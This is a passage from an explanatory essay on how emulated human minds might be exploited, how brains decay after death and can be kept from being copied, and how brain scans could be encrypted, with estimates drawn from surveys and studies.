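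Some harm could come from mistakes. Sandberg warns that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, whom researchers would have a duty to look after. Gizmodo reports that he also worries an emulation might have an existence not worth experiencing and be unable to say what it wants. At $350 million a year, few laboratories could afford to look after such a person for long. They could save the emulation's state and stop running it, which costs little, but they might never start it again.

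Experiments are probably the most likely way for an emulated person to be harmed, because making the first human emulation is itself an experiment on the emulated person. The first few attempts will probably go wrong in some way. Most researchers would try to prevent suffering, and the person might have agreed to the risks before being emulated, so many of these cases would be accidents rather than exploitation.

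### Interrogation and blackmail

An interrogator who controls an emulation can rewind it after every failed trick or threat. If each attempt has a chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 300 attempts would succeed about 95 percent of the time. At an hour each, they would cost $12 million, which an intelligence agency might well pay for an important secret. A program that starts from the same state and gets exactly the same inputs does the same thing, so the interrogator would have to vary each attempt, and similar tricks would tend to fail together. The number of attempts actually needed would therefore depend on how inventive the interrogator was.

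The interrogator also has to recognise a true answer, which is easier for a password than for the name of an accomplice. Rewinding might help here too, because an invented name may change each time, while a real memory should stay the same. Hanson suggests that emulations might read one another's surface thoughts, if someone could put the matching parts of two brains into matching states.

Interrogators need the one person who knows the secret, or one of a few. Emulating that person would cost a huge sum and kill them if they were still alive, and the secret might be worthless by the time the emulation was finished. Passwords change and plans go out of date, so a brain preserved today would contain very little that a spy could use in 50 years. The people most at risk would be those who know something that stays valuable for decades. An existing scan would be much more tempting, because the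 interrogator would only have to pay to run it.

Blackmailers also need a particular person. They could threaten to hurt an emulated woman unless her son paid, or use what they learned from her against people she knew. But the son couldn't check that they had deleted every copy after he paid, so he would have less reason to pay. The blackmailers might not need her brain, because AI can imitate a voice and a face for a tiny fraction of the cost, and a frightened relative might not notice the difference. Emulation would help blackmailers most when they needed real secrets, or when the family knew that someone had stolen a scan.

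### Punishment and cruelty

A government might want to punish an emulated person for longer than a human lifetime, or punish someone who died before facing trial. Mikkelsen imagines a religious group that gets hold of a copy of someone it considers a sinner and runs it in an endless hell. Such punishers would want to punish the particular person they blamed. If the emulation wasn't the same person as the original, they would be torturing an innocent person, although they might not accept that.

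At current prices, a hundred-year sentence in an emulated prison would cost $35 billion, so a state would need to be rich and extremely vindictive to impose one. It would also need to have the person's brain. Dictators already punish living people and their relatives much more cheaply, so an emulated prison is unlikely to be a priority for now.

Some people would hurt an emulation because they enjoyed it. People already abuse children and animals, knowing that their victims can feel pain. This is better evidence than the tormenting of video game characters, which is poor evidence because nearly all players know that the characters feel nothing. An emulated victim couldn't run away or show injuries to a doctor, and an abuser could persuade himself that the victim was only a program.

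Sadists are rare, and almost none of them could spend $40,000 an hour to run an emulation. But a private abuser wouldn't need to make a profit, so falling prices would matter more for private cruelty than for forced work. Once running an emulation cost only a dollar or so an hour, emulated people's main protection from private abusers would be the difficulty of getting a copy.

### Whose mind the exploiter needs

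| Kind of exploitation | Main motive | Whose mind is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forced work | Money | Anyone able and cooperative |
| Experiments | Knowledge, or a safer product | Usually anyone |
| Interrogation | Secrets | Someone who knows them |
| Blackmail | Money or influence | Someone the target cares about, or who knows the target's secrets |
| Punishment | Revenge, deterrence or religious belief | The person blamed |
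| Cruelty | Enjoyment | Usually anyone, unless the abuser has a grudge |

If any human mind will do, exploiters will take the easiest one to get. A single leaked scan might supply all of them, as Acevedo's does in "Lena", so they would have little reason to look for an ordinary person's preserved brain. Early volunteers whose scans worked and had spread widely would be in the most danger.

Exploiters who need a particular person can't substitute somebody else, so they would have a reason to break into a well-guarded archive. Most people don't know a secret worth millions of dollars or have enemies who would pay to punish them after death. A head of state or the heir to a large fortune is at much greater risk.

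### Whether attackers or defenders win

Someone who wants to exploit an emulated person but has no lawful copy has to steal one and find somewhere to run it. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that the danger from emulation depends strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. The paper is about whether the technology could be catastrophic for the world, but the same argument applies to the danger to emulated people.

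If owners can keep control of their processors, anyone who wants to run an emulation has to pay for the hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg consider the technology comparatively safe in that case, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. A thief could then also run a stolen mind at someone else's expense, so high running costs would no longer protect it.

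Eckersley and Sandberg apply similar reasoning to openness. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, publishing the methods and software seems to make emulation safer. If the computers are bound to be insecure, publishing may make emulation more dangerous, presumably because more people could then run emulations they stole. They tentatively favour openness because they see some reasons to think that the computers can be secured. A volunteer could support publishing the software that runs emulations but refuse to have their own scan published.

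Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it came early, while computers were slow and its effects would build up gradually. Some of that advantage is gone, since the largest data centres can probably hold a human brain model now. But a thief would still need about 20,000 chips and up to 14 megawatts of power to run a stolen scan, and somebody would notice if that much were stolen. For the first decade or two, a stolen scan would be useful mainly to governments and large companies, which have their own machines.

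Security that keeps out thieves doesn't protect an emulated person from a cruel owner. Chomanski imagines a genie who will save a frozen embryo only if a man called Balthasar will always be able to alter the child's personality or kill it by remote control. Accepting seems fine if everyone in Balthasar's world reliably does what justice requires, but it is plainly wrong if people there enjoy hurting others. Real people are somewhere in between, so Chomanski concludes that whether it is right to create emulations depends on what the people around them can be expected to do.

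He suggests letting emulated people pay competing companies to protect them, so that no single owner or official has complete power over them. This assumes they can earn more than they cost to run. They couldn't if running them cost $40,000 an hour, and if competition pushed wages down to running costs, they would have little to spend on protection. The plan might work for a rich person's emulation, but it would give the least help to emulated people who are least able to leave.

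### Does every copy eventually fall to a sadist?

Some people argue that anyone who is copied will almost certainly be tortured eventually. They say that a program can last indefinitely and there will always be some sadists, so even if the chance of a sadist getting hold of a copy is small in any one year, it will approach certainty over a long enough time.

If the yearly chance p never changes, this is correct. The chance of at least one capture within N years is

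1 − (1 − p)^N

and a constant 1 percent a year gives 63 percent over a century. But if the chance starts at 1 percent and halves every decade, the total never goes much above 18 percent, however long the copy lasts.

| Years | Always 1 percent a year | 1 percent a year, halving each decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 50 | 39 percent | 18 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent | 18 percent |
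| 500 | 99 percent | 18 percent |

Capture is certain eventually only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. Even then, it can take too long to matter. If the chance was 1 percent in the first year, 1/2 percent in the second, 1/3 percent in the third and so on, capture would eventually be certain. But it would take about 10^43 years to become as likely as it is after a century at a constant 1 percent.

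Nobody knows which of these patterns is closest to the truth. The yearly chance might fall as laws and security improve and an old scan becomes less interesting, or it might rise because hardware will get cheaper and thieves may learn to break the encryption on old files. One version of the argument takes its 1 percent from the rate of violent crime in the United States, but that rate is almost useless for estimating how often people would steal and torture a stored mind.

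The risk depends as much on the number of copies as on the number of years. If ten organisations each held a copy, and each had an independent 1 percent chance a year of losing it to a sadist, the total risk over ten years would equal that of one copy over a century. The risk would be very low for a person whose only copy was deleted after a year, but high for someone copied as widely as Acevedo. The argument is therefore a good reason to limit copies and delete unneeded ones, but not proof that everyone who is copied will be tortured.

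### Hanson's reply about cruelty

Hanson replied that people who worry about this should decide whether they care about the total amount of torture or its share of all experience. If they care only about the total, they should fear any growing civilisation, with or without emulation. They have less reason to worry about the share, because torture doesn't usually make money. Even if some rich people paid for a lot of it, most emulated lives would contain none.

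But a small share of a huge population is still a lot of people. If there were a trillion emulated people and one in a million was being tortured, there would be a million victims.

A person's risk also depends on how many copies of them exist. If one in a million copies were tortured, somebody with a single copy would have little to fear, but a popular worker with a billion copies could expect about a thousand of them to be tortured. Since a large emulated workforce looks unlikely, hardly anyone should expect to have that many copies, and there would probably be far fewer victims in total.

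Hanson's reply is strongest against cruelty for its own sake. Interrogation can be profitable, and his own account of plantation slavery describes owners who probably got more work out of people by threatening them with pain. Lack of profit also protects emulated people less as costs fall, because people spend money on things they enjoy.

A calculation in the same debate was meant to show how cheap torture could become. It assumed that an emulation would one day need only 20 watts, as a living brain does, and that the 900 kilowatt-hours an American household uses in a month would then run one for a hundred years. The correct figure is about five years:

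900,000 watt-hours ÷ 20 watts = 45,000 hours ≈ 5.1 years

On today's chips, using 14 megawatts, the same electricity would last less than four minutes. The long-term worry remains despite the mistake, because with 20-watt hardware an ordinary household's electricity supply could run about 60 emulated people continuously. Hanson thinks suitably designed computers could eventually use much less energy than a brain.

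### Why this doesn't justify destroying other people's brains

It would be a terrible wrong to destroy other people's brains so that nobody could ever copy them, though some people have taken the inevitability argument to mean that this would be kind. People are entitled to decide which risks to take with their own futures, and many would accept some danger for a chance to go on living. Killing them, or destroying a brain they had chosen to preserve, would take that chance away without their consent.

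The argument also includes the possible torture but leaves out everything good that might happen to an emulated person. The same reasoning would make it kind to kill anyone alive today, since any of us might one day suffer badly. Some defenders of the argument answer that an emulation's suffering could go on without limit, but its happiness could too, and either would cost money for hardware and electricity.

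The argument for destroying a person's brain to prevent torture depends on how likely it is that the brain will be copied, that a sadist will get the copy, and that the suffering will outweigh the rest of the emulated person's life. No one has evidence for these probabilities. A sadist who didn't care whose mind it was would also use someone else's, so destroying one person's brain might not prevent any torture. People who decide against being copied themselves are in a different position, because they are giving up only their own chance of a longer life.

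## Can a person make sure their brain is never copied?

People who don't want their brains copied usually don't need to do anything. After an ordinary death the brain starts to digest itself, and within days or weeks it loses nearly all the fine structure that a scanner would need. Only unusual conditions or deliberate effort can stop this. A living brain is safer still, because no known method can map it, so someone who fears being copied gains nothing by dying sooner. The choices that matter are about what happens to the brain after a natural death.

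### The point of no return

Ralph Merkle, whose 1989 report helped launch the idea of emulation, proposed the standard test for whether a brain has decayed too far. In *Information-Theoretic Death*, he considers a person dead once the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them even in principle. He first published this criterion in *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992).

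Legal death can come much earlier, or even by mistake: a court may declare a sailor dead while he is living on a desert island. Merkle compares the brain to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working at once, but its files are still on the disk.

Merkle wants people to remain recoverable, while someone who refuses copying wants to be sure they are not. The words "in principle" make that harder to confirm, because they set the limit by the laws of physics rather than by today's microscopes. *Reading the Unreadable*, an essay in favour of cryonics, compares the problem to reading the scrolls buried by Vesuvius, which looked ruined until new techniques revealed some of the text. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that damaged means unreadable. But much of the ink in the scrolls stayed in place, whereas the structures in a decaying brain break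 down.

There is also no sharp boundary between a mind that survives and one that is lost. One respondent to the survey by McKenzie and colleagues wrote that "death is not all or nothing" and counted a person as lost when at least half of the mind was gone. A brain could be far too damaged to copy and still contain a few readable fragments.

### How a brain decays

*Postmortem changes in brain cell structure* (Krassner, Kauffman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 172 studies of what happens to brain cells after death. Without blood, the cells quickly run out of energy, and the pumps that push sodium out of them stop. Sodium and water flow in, and many cells swell, especially astrocytes. Calcium builds up and activates enzymes that cut up proteins. Small sacs of digestive enzymes begin to leak. Eventually the cell membranes tear, the protein mesh that gives each cell its shape dissolves, and the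 tissue turns to paste and then to liquid. Bacteria speed this up later but contribute little on the first day.

Cells change shape within minutes, but the pattern of connections between them lasts longer, and a copy depends more on that pattern than on the cells' exact shapes. In one study of human cortex, researchers could recognise fewer synapses as time passed but saw no sign that the synapses were disintegrating. Swollen neighbouring cells had probably compressed the synapses, making them hard to see in thin slices. A three-dimensional scan might still have found them.

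Some methods can detect brain structure long after death. Using a dye that sticks to fats, one team could still see dendritic spines 28 hours after sudden deaths. Another team could detect a synaptic protein after more than 96 hours. Other structures break down sooner. In mice, the branches of neurons that receive signals had begun to look like strings of beads by six hours after death. Krassner and colleagues conclude that membrane structure usually disappears over several hours to several days.

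### How long the wiring lasts

Temperature greatly affects how quickly a brain decays after death. In *Ultrastructural Characterization of Prolonged Normothermic and Cold Cerebral Ischemia*, De Wolf, Phaedra and colleagues (2020) kept dead rats at body temperature or at freezing point and examined their brains with an electron microscope.

| Change in the rat brain | At 37°C | At 0°C |
|---|---|---|
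| First signs of energy loss | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Synapses degrading | 6 hours | 1 week |
| Advanced tissue death | 36 hours | 2 months |

Cooling slowed the damage to synapses 28-fold. If each degree of cooling slows decay by the same proportion, the time until synapses degrade at temperature T is roughly

6 hours × 28^((37 − T) / 37)

That gives about 28 hours in a room at 20°C and five days in a mortuary refrigerator at 4°C. Human brains probably last somewhat longer, since Krassner and colleagues found signs that brains decay faster in small animals with a fast metabolism. But a human head takes hours to cool, and the brain decays quickly while it is still warm.

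McKenzie and colleagues asked biostasis practitioners to estimate when at least 95 percent of a human brain's synapses would become impossible to trace, even with the best future technology. The practitioners had to assume that cooling began within minutes of blood flow stopping. Most said the chance that this point had passed would reach 50 percent somewhere between 3–6 hours and 2–5 days. The answers rose most steeply at 12–24 hours. Most said it would be nearly certain somewhere between 1–2 days and 5–10 days.

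These answers are hard to interpret because the question described the threshold in two ways. The first was the point when it becomes impossible to trace at least 95 percent of synapses, which happens once slightly more than 5 percent are lost. The second was the point when at least 95 percent become impossible to trace, which requires losing nearly all of them. McKenzie and colleagues report the results in the second sense, but some respondents may have answered in the first. Even in the second sense, up to 5 percent of 170 trillion synapses, or 8.5 trillion, might still be traceable.

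The researchers call the threshold arbitrary, since nobody knows how many synapses a person can lose before their memories are gone. In one experiment, neurons in the visual cortex responded to nearly the same visual patterns after losing whole branches and thousands of synapses. Someone who wants certainty would therefore need to allow more time than these estimates suggest.

The evidence also comes from a small group of people. Several practitioners said they relied on the rat study, and two of its researchers helped write the survey. People who hope to preserve brains have a reason to believe that wiring lasts a long time, so it may not last as long as they estimate.

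Even when people try to be preserved, their brains often decay first. The practitioners estimated the risks for someone who had signed up and died within the next month. For each problem, they assumed everything else had gone well. On average, they gave a 34 percent chance that nobody would discover the death soon enough, and a 36 percent chance that it would happen too far from a provider. Long delays are normal for people who have made no arrangements.

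### Cremation, burial and donated tissue

Cremation removes any remaining doubt about whether a brain could be copied. Merkle, who wants brains to survive, says that burning the structure and stirring the ashes is an effective way to cause information-theoretic death, and notes that people destroy classified documents the same way. Even he sees no way to recover the brain without a change in known physics, such as time travel. Funerals also tend to take place days or weeks after death, so most brains have decayed considerably before cremation.

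Burial usually gives the same result more slowly. The thicker, better-insulated nerve fibres last longest. *Optimization of ultrastructural preservation of human brain for transmission electron microscopy* reports that the fatty sheaths around nerve fibres were still visible in human tissue after long delays, although the finer structures inside the fibres were increasingly degraded. A brain in that state might show where some fibres ran, but it would be a very poor guide to which cells they signalled to.

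Embalming might accidentally preserve part of the brain if it is done soon enough after death. Embalmers usually pump the arteries with a fluid containing formaldehyde, a chemical from the same family as Nectome's fixative. Krassner and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers pumped fixative through guinea pig brains up to 23.5 hours after death and reported no problems with its flow. In people, clots and swollen tissue often block the vessels, so preservation would probably be patchy. Anyone who wants to be buried and wants their brain to decay has reason to decline embalming.

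Donating a whole brain to research carries the highest risk of these choices, though it is still low. Brain banks usually receive brains between a few hours and several days after death, and many put the tissue straight into fixative. Even if soaking began immediately after death, eight of the practitioners thought it unlikely to preserve the wiring throughout the brain, six thought it likely, and most of the rest were unsure. The fixative has to seep inward, so the deep regions decay until it reaches them. Banks also tend to cut brains up and send pieces to different laboratories.

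Brain donation helps researchers understand diseases such as Alzheimer's, and many donors will reasonably decide that this outweighs the remote risk of their brain being copied. A worried donor could ask how long the brain bank keeps tissue and whether it will cremate what is left.

After an autopsy, a pathologist may keep small blocks of brain tissue in wax for decades. Twenty blocks of 1.6 cubic centimetres each would contain less than 3 percent of a brain, and wax processing washes out much of the fat in cell membranes.

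Samples from surgery are much better preserved, because they come from a living patient and technicians can chemically fix them within minutes. *Cryopreservation of brain cell structure* (McKenzie, Thorn and colleagues, 2024) reports that thin pieces also survive deep cooling well if technicians first soak them in antifreeze chemicals. Someone might one day read the wiring in a cubic centimetre of tissue, but that is less than a thousandth of a brain, too little to make a copy of the patient. People therefore have no reason to refuse an operation or a biopsy for fear of being copied.

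| What happens to the brain | How much is left | Could it support a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Cremation | Nothing readable | No |
| Burial without embalming | Almost none of the fine wiring after a few weeks | Almost certainly not |
| Burial after embalming | Perhaps some fixed patches | Very unlikely |
| Donation of the whole brain | Possibly much of the outer brain, if fixed quickly | Unlikely, but the hardest case to rule out |
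| Blocks kept after an autopsy | A few percent, in poor condition | No |
| Surgical sample | Excellent detail in a tiny volume | No |

### Ancient brains that did not decay

Some brains last for thousands of years without anyone preserving them. Morton-Hayward, Anderson and colleagues compiled records of more than 4,400 naturally preserved brains in *Human brains preserve in diverse environments for at least 12 000 years*. Drying, freezing, tanning and the conversion of fat into a soap-like substance explain many cases, usually those where other soft tissue also survived. But in more than 1,300 cases, the brain was the only soft tissue left.

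Science News Explores' *Analyze This* reports that an unknown process seems to have preserved those brains, and that most came from wet places such as lake beds, wells and shipwrecks. The oldest is 12,000 years old.

Such survival is rare. Very roughly 100 billion people have died in the past 12,000 years, so 4,400 brains is about one for every 23 million deaths. The true proportion must be higher, because archaeologists have opened only a tiny fraction of graves. But it would have to be thousands of times higher before an ordinary burial carried much risk.

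A brain's wiring can also be lost even when its folds survive. Ancient brains have typically shrunk to about a fifth of their original size, and the chemistry that preserved them has also altered them. The University of Oxford says that researchers have found many ancient biomolecules in these brains but have tested fewer than 1 percent of them for such molecules. Finding a protein shows only that some material survived, while reading a memory would require proteins and membranes to have stayed in place across billions of cells.

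Frozen bodies are a more serious exception, because cold slows every step of decay. Someone lost on a glacier might freeze before the brain had decayed much, although ice crystals would tear the tissue. Recovering and cremating the body would remove the possibility of copying the brain.

### Preservation with an out-clause

Some people want a chance of revival but fear what might happen to them afterward. *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, an online discussion among people interested in cryonics, considers an "out-clause" for them. Before death, they would list dangers, such as a violent dictator's army about to take over, and the organisation storing their brain would take it out of storage if one of these appeared. The person who proposed this accepted that it couldn't eliminate the risk.

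The clause works only if several things go right:

P(it works) = P(a warning comes in time) × P(custodians recognise it) × P(they can and will act)

With made-up chances of 50, 80 and 70 percent, it would work 28 percent of the time. Participants in the discussion pointed out ways each of the three can fail.

A hostile government or a dangerous AI might take control too suddenly for anyone to react. The proposer suggested using early signs as triggers, so that custodians would act once a disaster became likely. This helps with slow changes, but early signs are often false alarms.

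Custodians might also misread the instructions. A phrase like "a cruel government" leaves a lot to their judgement, and a corrupt custodian could use the vagueness as an excuse to discard brains that cost money to store. After several centuries, people might not understand the language the instructions were written in. One participant was about 65 percent sure that the benefits of precise instructions outweighed these dangers.

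Finally, custodians might understand the situation and still do nothing. A new law could forbid them to end storage, or they might refuse to risk prosecution. Some practitioners in McKenzie and colleagues' study worried that governments would seize preservation organisations' assets. Custodians could also be the ones who exploit the brains. The chances in the formula are therefore linked, and all are likely to be lowest in the worst futures.

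Ending storage by mistake can also deprive someone of a good revival. Suppose a preserved person has a 10 percent chance of a good revival and a 2 percent chance of an abusive one. A clause for ending storage that prevents 28 percent of abusive revivals lowers that risk by 0.56 percentage points. If it also prevents 5 percent of good revivals, it lowers the chance of a good revival by 0.5 percentage points. On these invented figures, the clause is worth having only if an abusive revival would be at least about as bad as a good one would be good.

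Another participant suggested postponing revival in bad times instead of giving up on it. This makes sense for someone who mainly worries about waking up during a war or a famine, but it does little to prevent theft, because the brain is available to steal for longer.

Other conditions can fail to protect against exploitation at all. The website Biostasis describes a strict one, under which nobody would attempt revival unless it carried a lower risk of information-theoretic death than continued storage. An emulation with many backups might easily meet that condition, even if its owner never let it stop working.

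A fixed end date would avoid many of these problems. The contract could require cremation after, say, 80 years unless a named trustee renewed the storage, so custodians wouldn't have to interpret world events. This arrangement would still depend on the custodians' honesty, and it might end storage shortly before a good revival became possible.

The method of preservation affects what happens to a brain if it is abandoned. A brain in liquid nitrogen thaws and decays, unless chemical fixation has already stabilised it. A brain fixed and embedded in resin may stay readable at room temperature indefinitely. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Do We Need a Noncryogenic Brain Preservation Prize?* presents this as an advantage, and a futurist writing there imagines such brains in bank deposit boxes, in travelling exhibitions or at home as family heirlooms. Many more people would then have access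 to them, and some would be careless. An out-clause for a fixed brain should therefore require cremation, because switching off a freezer may not destroy it.

No clause about tissue can undo a scan. Once someone has copied the file, cremating the brain destroys only the original.

### Refusing when scanning becomes possible

On Schons's optimistic forecast, someone who is 30 in 2026 would be in their early fifties when the first human emulation appears. On the median forecast from the neuroscientists' survey, they would have to live to almost 130 to see one. Many adults alive today may therefore never have to refuse a scan, but younger people can't count on that.

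If scanning still requires a dead brain in good condition, refusal will be fairly simple. A person could decline preservation, choose cremation and tell whoever will arrange the funeral. This should stop a company that wants only willing customers, and relatives who would like to preserve a parent's brain but respect the parent's wishes. The law determines how far the refusal binds relatives who would otherwise ignore it.

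Refusing to be scanned wouldn't stop a government or criminal prepared to kill someone for their brain or seize the body soon after death, though few people's brains contain anything that would justify the trouble. Someone who agreed to a scan and later regretted it on their copy's behalf would also have no way to recall the files.

The biggest change might be in the default. At present, if a person leaves no instructions, their brain almost always decays. If preservation became ordinary medical care, hospitals might begin it minutes after death unless the patient had refused, because delay ruins the result. People who did not want to be preserved would then need to record a refusal in advance, as some now do with orders not to resuscitate.

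Practitioners don't expect regulators to approve brain preservation for medical use soon. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 of them when a regulator in the United States or another large country would first approve a procedure. Eight didn't know, five chose 2060–2100, five chose earlier dates, two chose the following century and two said never. Even after approval, preservation wouldn't be automatic, so a person who wants to refuse it should have years of warning.

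Social pressure to be copied could be harder to resist than pressure from any hospital. If most of a man's family had been copied and seemed happy, they might see his refusal as a decision to abandon them, though he would still be entitled to refuse.

### Rebuilding a person from what they leave behind

Cremation destroys the brain but not the person's emails, photographs, voice recordings or DNA. Someone might try to reconstruct the person's mind from these.

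Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a diary, and argue that such records hold far too little information to copy a brain. A diary captures very little of what is in a brain, so a vast number of different brains could have produced the same one.

Rough numbers show how narrow the channel is. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 80 years says about 470 million words. At 10 bits a word, a perfect transcript would contain

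4.7 × 10^8 words × 10 bits ≈ 4.7 × 10^9 bits

A list of the brain's connections and their strengths takes about 7.5 × 10^15 bits, 1.6 million times as many. Much of that wiring may have nothing to do with what makes a person distinctive, so the real gap could be smaller. Eighty years of video at 3 million bits a second would take about as many bits as the wiring list, but it would show what happened in front of the person, not which parts they noticed, misremembered or kept secret.

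The transhumanist writer Alexey Turchin is more hopeful. In *Digital Immortality* (2018), he proposes that people record as much of their lives as they can, so that a future superintelligent AI can reconstruct them from the records, their DNA and a deep understanding of how minds work. He has also suggested that the AI might simulate human history to recover people who left few traces. More recently, he has made chatbots of real people, including himself, by giving a language model a very long description of each one.

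A superintelligent AI could infer more from a diary than a biographer could. For example, it might work out an unmentioned illness from changes in someone's handwriting. But if two different childhood memories would have led to exactly the same records, even a superintelligent AI could not tell which one was real. It would have to guess, as it would about a very large part of the person's life.

A language model trained on a person's writings can sometimes fool experts on that person's work. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained a model on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked experts on his work to pick his real answer from a set of five. The experts were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Dennett had published an unusually large amount about his opinions, so he was a favourable case for imitation.

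Park and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with 1,052 ordinary Americans. They interviewed each person for about two hours and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as each person. Its answers matched the person's about 69 percent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81 percent of the time, so the model did 85 percent as well as they did.

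Much of that accuracy may reflect what similar people think rather than a close copy of the individual. Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models of individuals with the real people across 19 studies. The models were about 75 percent accurate, no better than models given only facts such as age and sex. Personal details did improve the correlation between a model's answers and the person's, but it was still only about 0.2. Newer language models may imitate people better, but they can't supply memories that the records don't contain.

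Genes don't contain a person's memories. Identical twins start with almost the same DNA and often grow up in the same house, yet neither has the other's memories. One of McKenzie and colleagues' practitioners imagined making a clone from a cell sample and giving it detailed records of the dead person's experiences and hopes, then asked, "Have you got the person back if you do that?" The answer is no on the bodily view of identity. It is probably also no on the psychological view, because the clone would know about the original's life from the records without remembering it.

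A reconstruction could still do harm. A fraudster could use it to deceive a widow or to guess how someone would answer a security question, but it couldn't reveal a password the person had never written down or told anyone. If someone adjusted a conscious generic emulation until it matched a dead woman's letters, it might suffer and believe it was her, but it would almost certainly be someone new.

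Other people's brains are a better source of information about a person than any archive. A man can burn his letters and choose cremation, but if his sister agrees to be copied, her emulation would remember what he told her.

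## Can a scan or a running emulation be locked against misuse?

Existing encryption can lock a stored brain scan very securely. Locking a mind while someone else's computer runs it is much harder, because a computer normally has to read a program to run it. Some cryptographic methods avoid this problem, but they are far too slow for an emulation and don't stop every kind of abuse.

### Encrypting a stored scan

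A custodian would probably encrypt a scan with AES, a standard cipher that uses one secret key to scramble and restore data. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. A quantum computer could search them in roughly 2^128 steps, which is still more than 10^38. Encrypting the scan takes little work by comparison, since a processor that handles a gigabyte a second would need 11 days to encrypt a 0.94-petabyte wiring list with synaptic strengths.

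AI has begun to find weaknesses in ciphers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a version of AES weakened by using fewer rounds of scrambling. The attack doesn't affect the full version that people use.

A bigger problem is that encryption can't protect copies made before the images were encrypted. Software needs readable images to trace neurons, so any technician with access at that stage could keep a copy. A careful project would encrypt the images as they left the microscopes and process them only on guarded machines.

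The person can't keep the key, because nobody can map their brain until they are dead. A single custodian might misuse it, or lose it and make the scan permanently unreadable. Splitting the key reduces both risks. To let any three of five custodians recover a key K, a program picks random numbers a and b and a large prime p, and gives custodian number x the value

f(x) = K + ax + bx² (mod p)

Three of these values determine the whole curve, and K is its value at x = 0. Two values fit every possible K equally well, so two dishonest custodians learn nothing about K.

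If each of the five custodians independently has a 10 percent chance of turning dishonest, the chance that at least three do is 0.9 percent. The same calculation applies to custodians losing their shares. But one court order could reach all five if they are in the same country, so they should be in different countries.

To start the emulation, three custodians would normally combine their shares on a machine, which would then hold the whole key. Multiparty computation avoids this by letting several parties compute jointly on data that none of them can read. Barak notes in a cryptography course text that they can even use a secret key without any of them learning it. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* suggests running digital minds this way. Several companies would each hold what looked like random numbers, and nobody could read the emulated person's thoughts unless enough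 of the companies conspired. But the companies would have to exchange data constantly, which would be extremely slow for a model with 170 trillion synapses.

### Stealing a scan now and decrypting it later

A thief who can't read an encrypted scan can keep it in the hope of decrypting it later. The US National Security Agency says that adversaries already collect encrypted information for this reason, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A scan could be just as useful in 50 years to someone who wants a worker or a victim. The owner can re-encrypt their own copy with a better cipher, but that doesn't protect the stolen copy.

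The most likely weak point is how the key is sent. People usually send keys over the internet with public-key encryption, and a large quantum computer could break the older kinds. The American government has adopted replacements, including ML-KEM, that rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM uses lattices with a regular structure because they allow shorter keys.

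On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems, which one of its unreleased models had found. As the problems grow, the algorithm's running time increases much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two of the main problems behind the new standards could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In a later update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he added that the computation required also grows exponentially with a lattice's rank, another measure of its size. The effect on real encryption may depend on whether somebody can eliminate this exponential growth.

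The attack is useless for now. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that it would need vastly more computation against ML-KEM than older attacks, which are already impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that lattice-based encryption is not broken. The panel advises combining methods based on different kinds of mathematics, so that an attacker has to break them all. It also sees the findings as evidence in favour of lattices without the special structure.

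Some threats to encryption may arrive before quantum computers do. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies have told American security agencies about discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, though the agencies see no immediate and widespread threat. The government's deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption run from 2030 to 2035 (MeriTalk, *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*), probably before anyone scans a whole human brain. But a scan might have to stay secret for a century, and nobody can promise that any public-key method will stay secure that long.

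A stored scan doesn't need one. A courier could carry the key, or the owner could use a one-time pad, which no computer can ever break. The owner generates a random file R as long as the scan S and combines the two bit by bit:

C = S ⊕ R

The result is 1 wherever the two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. C and R are each noise on their own, and only someone with both can recover S. For a 0.94-petabyte wiring list, each file would fill about 40 hard drives of 24 terabytes. The owner could keep the two sets of drives on different continents and destroy either set to erase the scan, provided no other copies exist. This protection works only while nobody is running the emulation.

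### A mind on someone else's machine

In *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?*, Witham (1993) asked two internet mailing lists whether a program could ever verify that it had privacy, and how people about to be uploaded could protect theirs. He allowed generous assumptions, including strong encryption, tamper-proof computers, operating systems with proven protection between programs, and people who could memorise things that nobody could decode from a copy of their memory. He still found the question hard, and an enemy could still copy the person and torture the information out of the copy.

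Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without being able to read them, solves part of Witham's problem. Given the encrypted forms of two numbers, an operator can calculate the encrypted forms of their sum and their product. Any computation can be built from additions and multiplications, so the operator could in principle turn an encrypted brain state into the next one:

Enc(S[t]) → Enc(S[t+1])

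The operator never sees the state S. But the emulated person's words also come out encrypted, so somebody with the key has to decrypt them, and if the operator has the key, they can read everything. Encryption also doesn't control what anyone does with the data, so even an operator without the key can run the wrong program, which could scramble the emulated person's memories without revealing them.

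A trusted friend could hold the key, pass messages in and out and check the operator's work. The emulated person would then depend on that friend for as long as the emulation ran.

### Christiano's secure home

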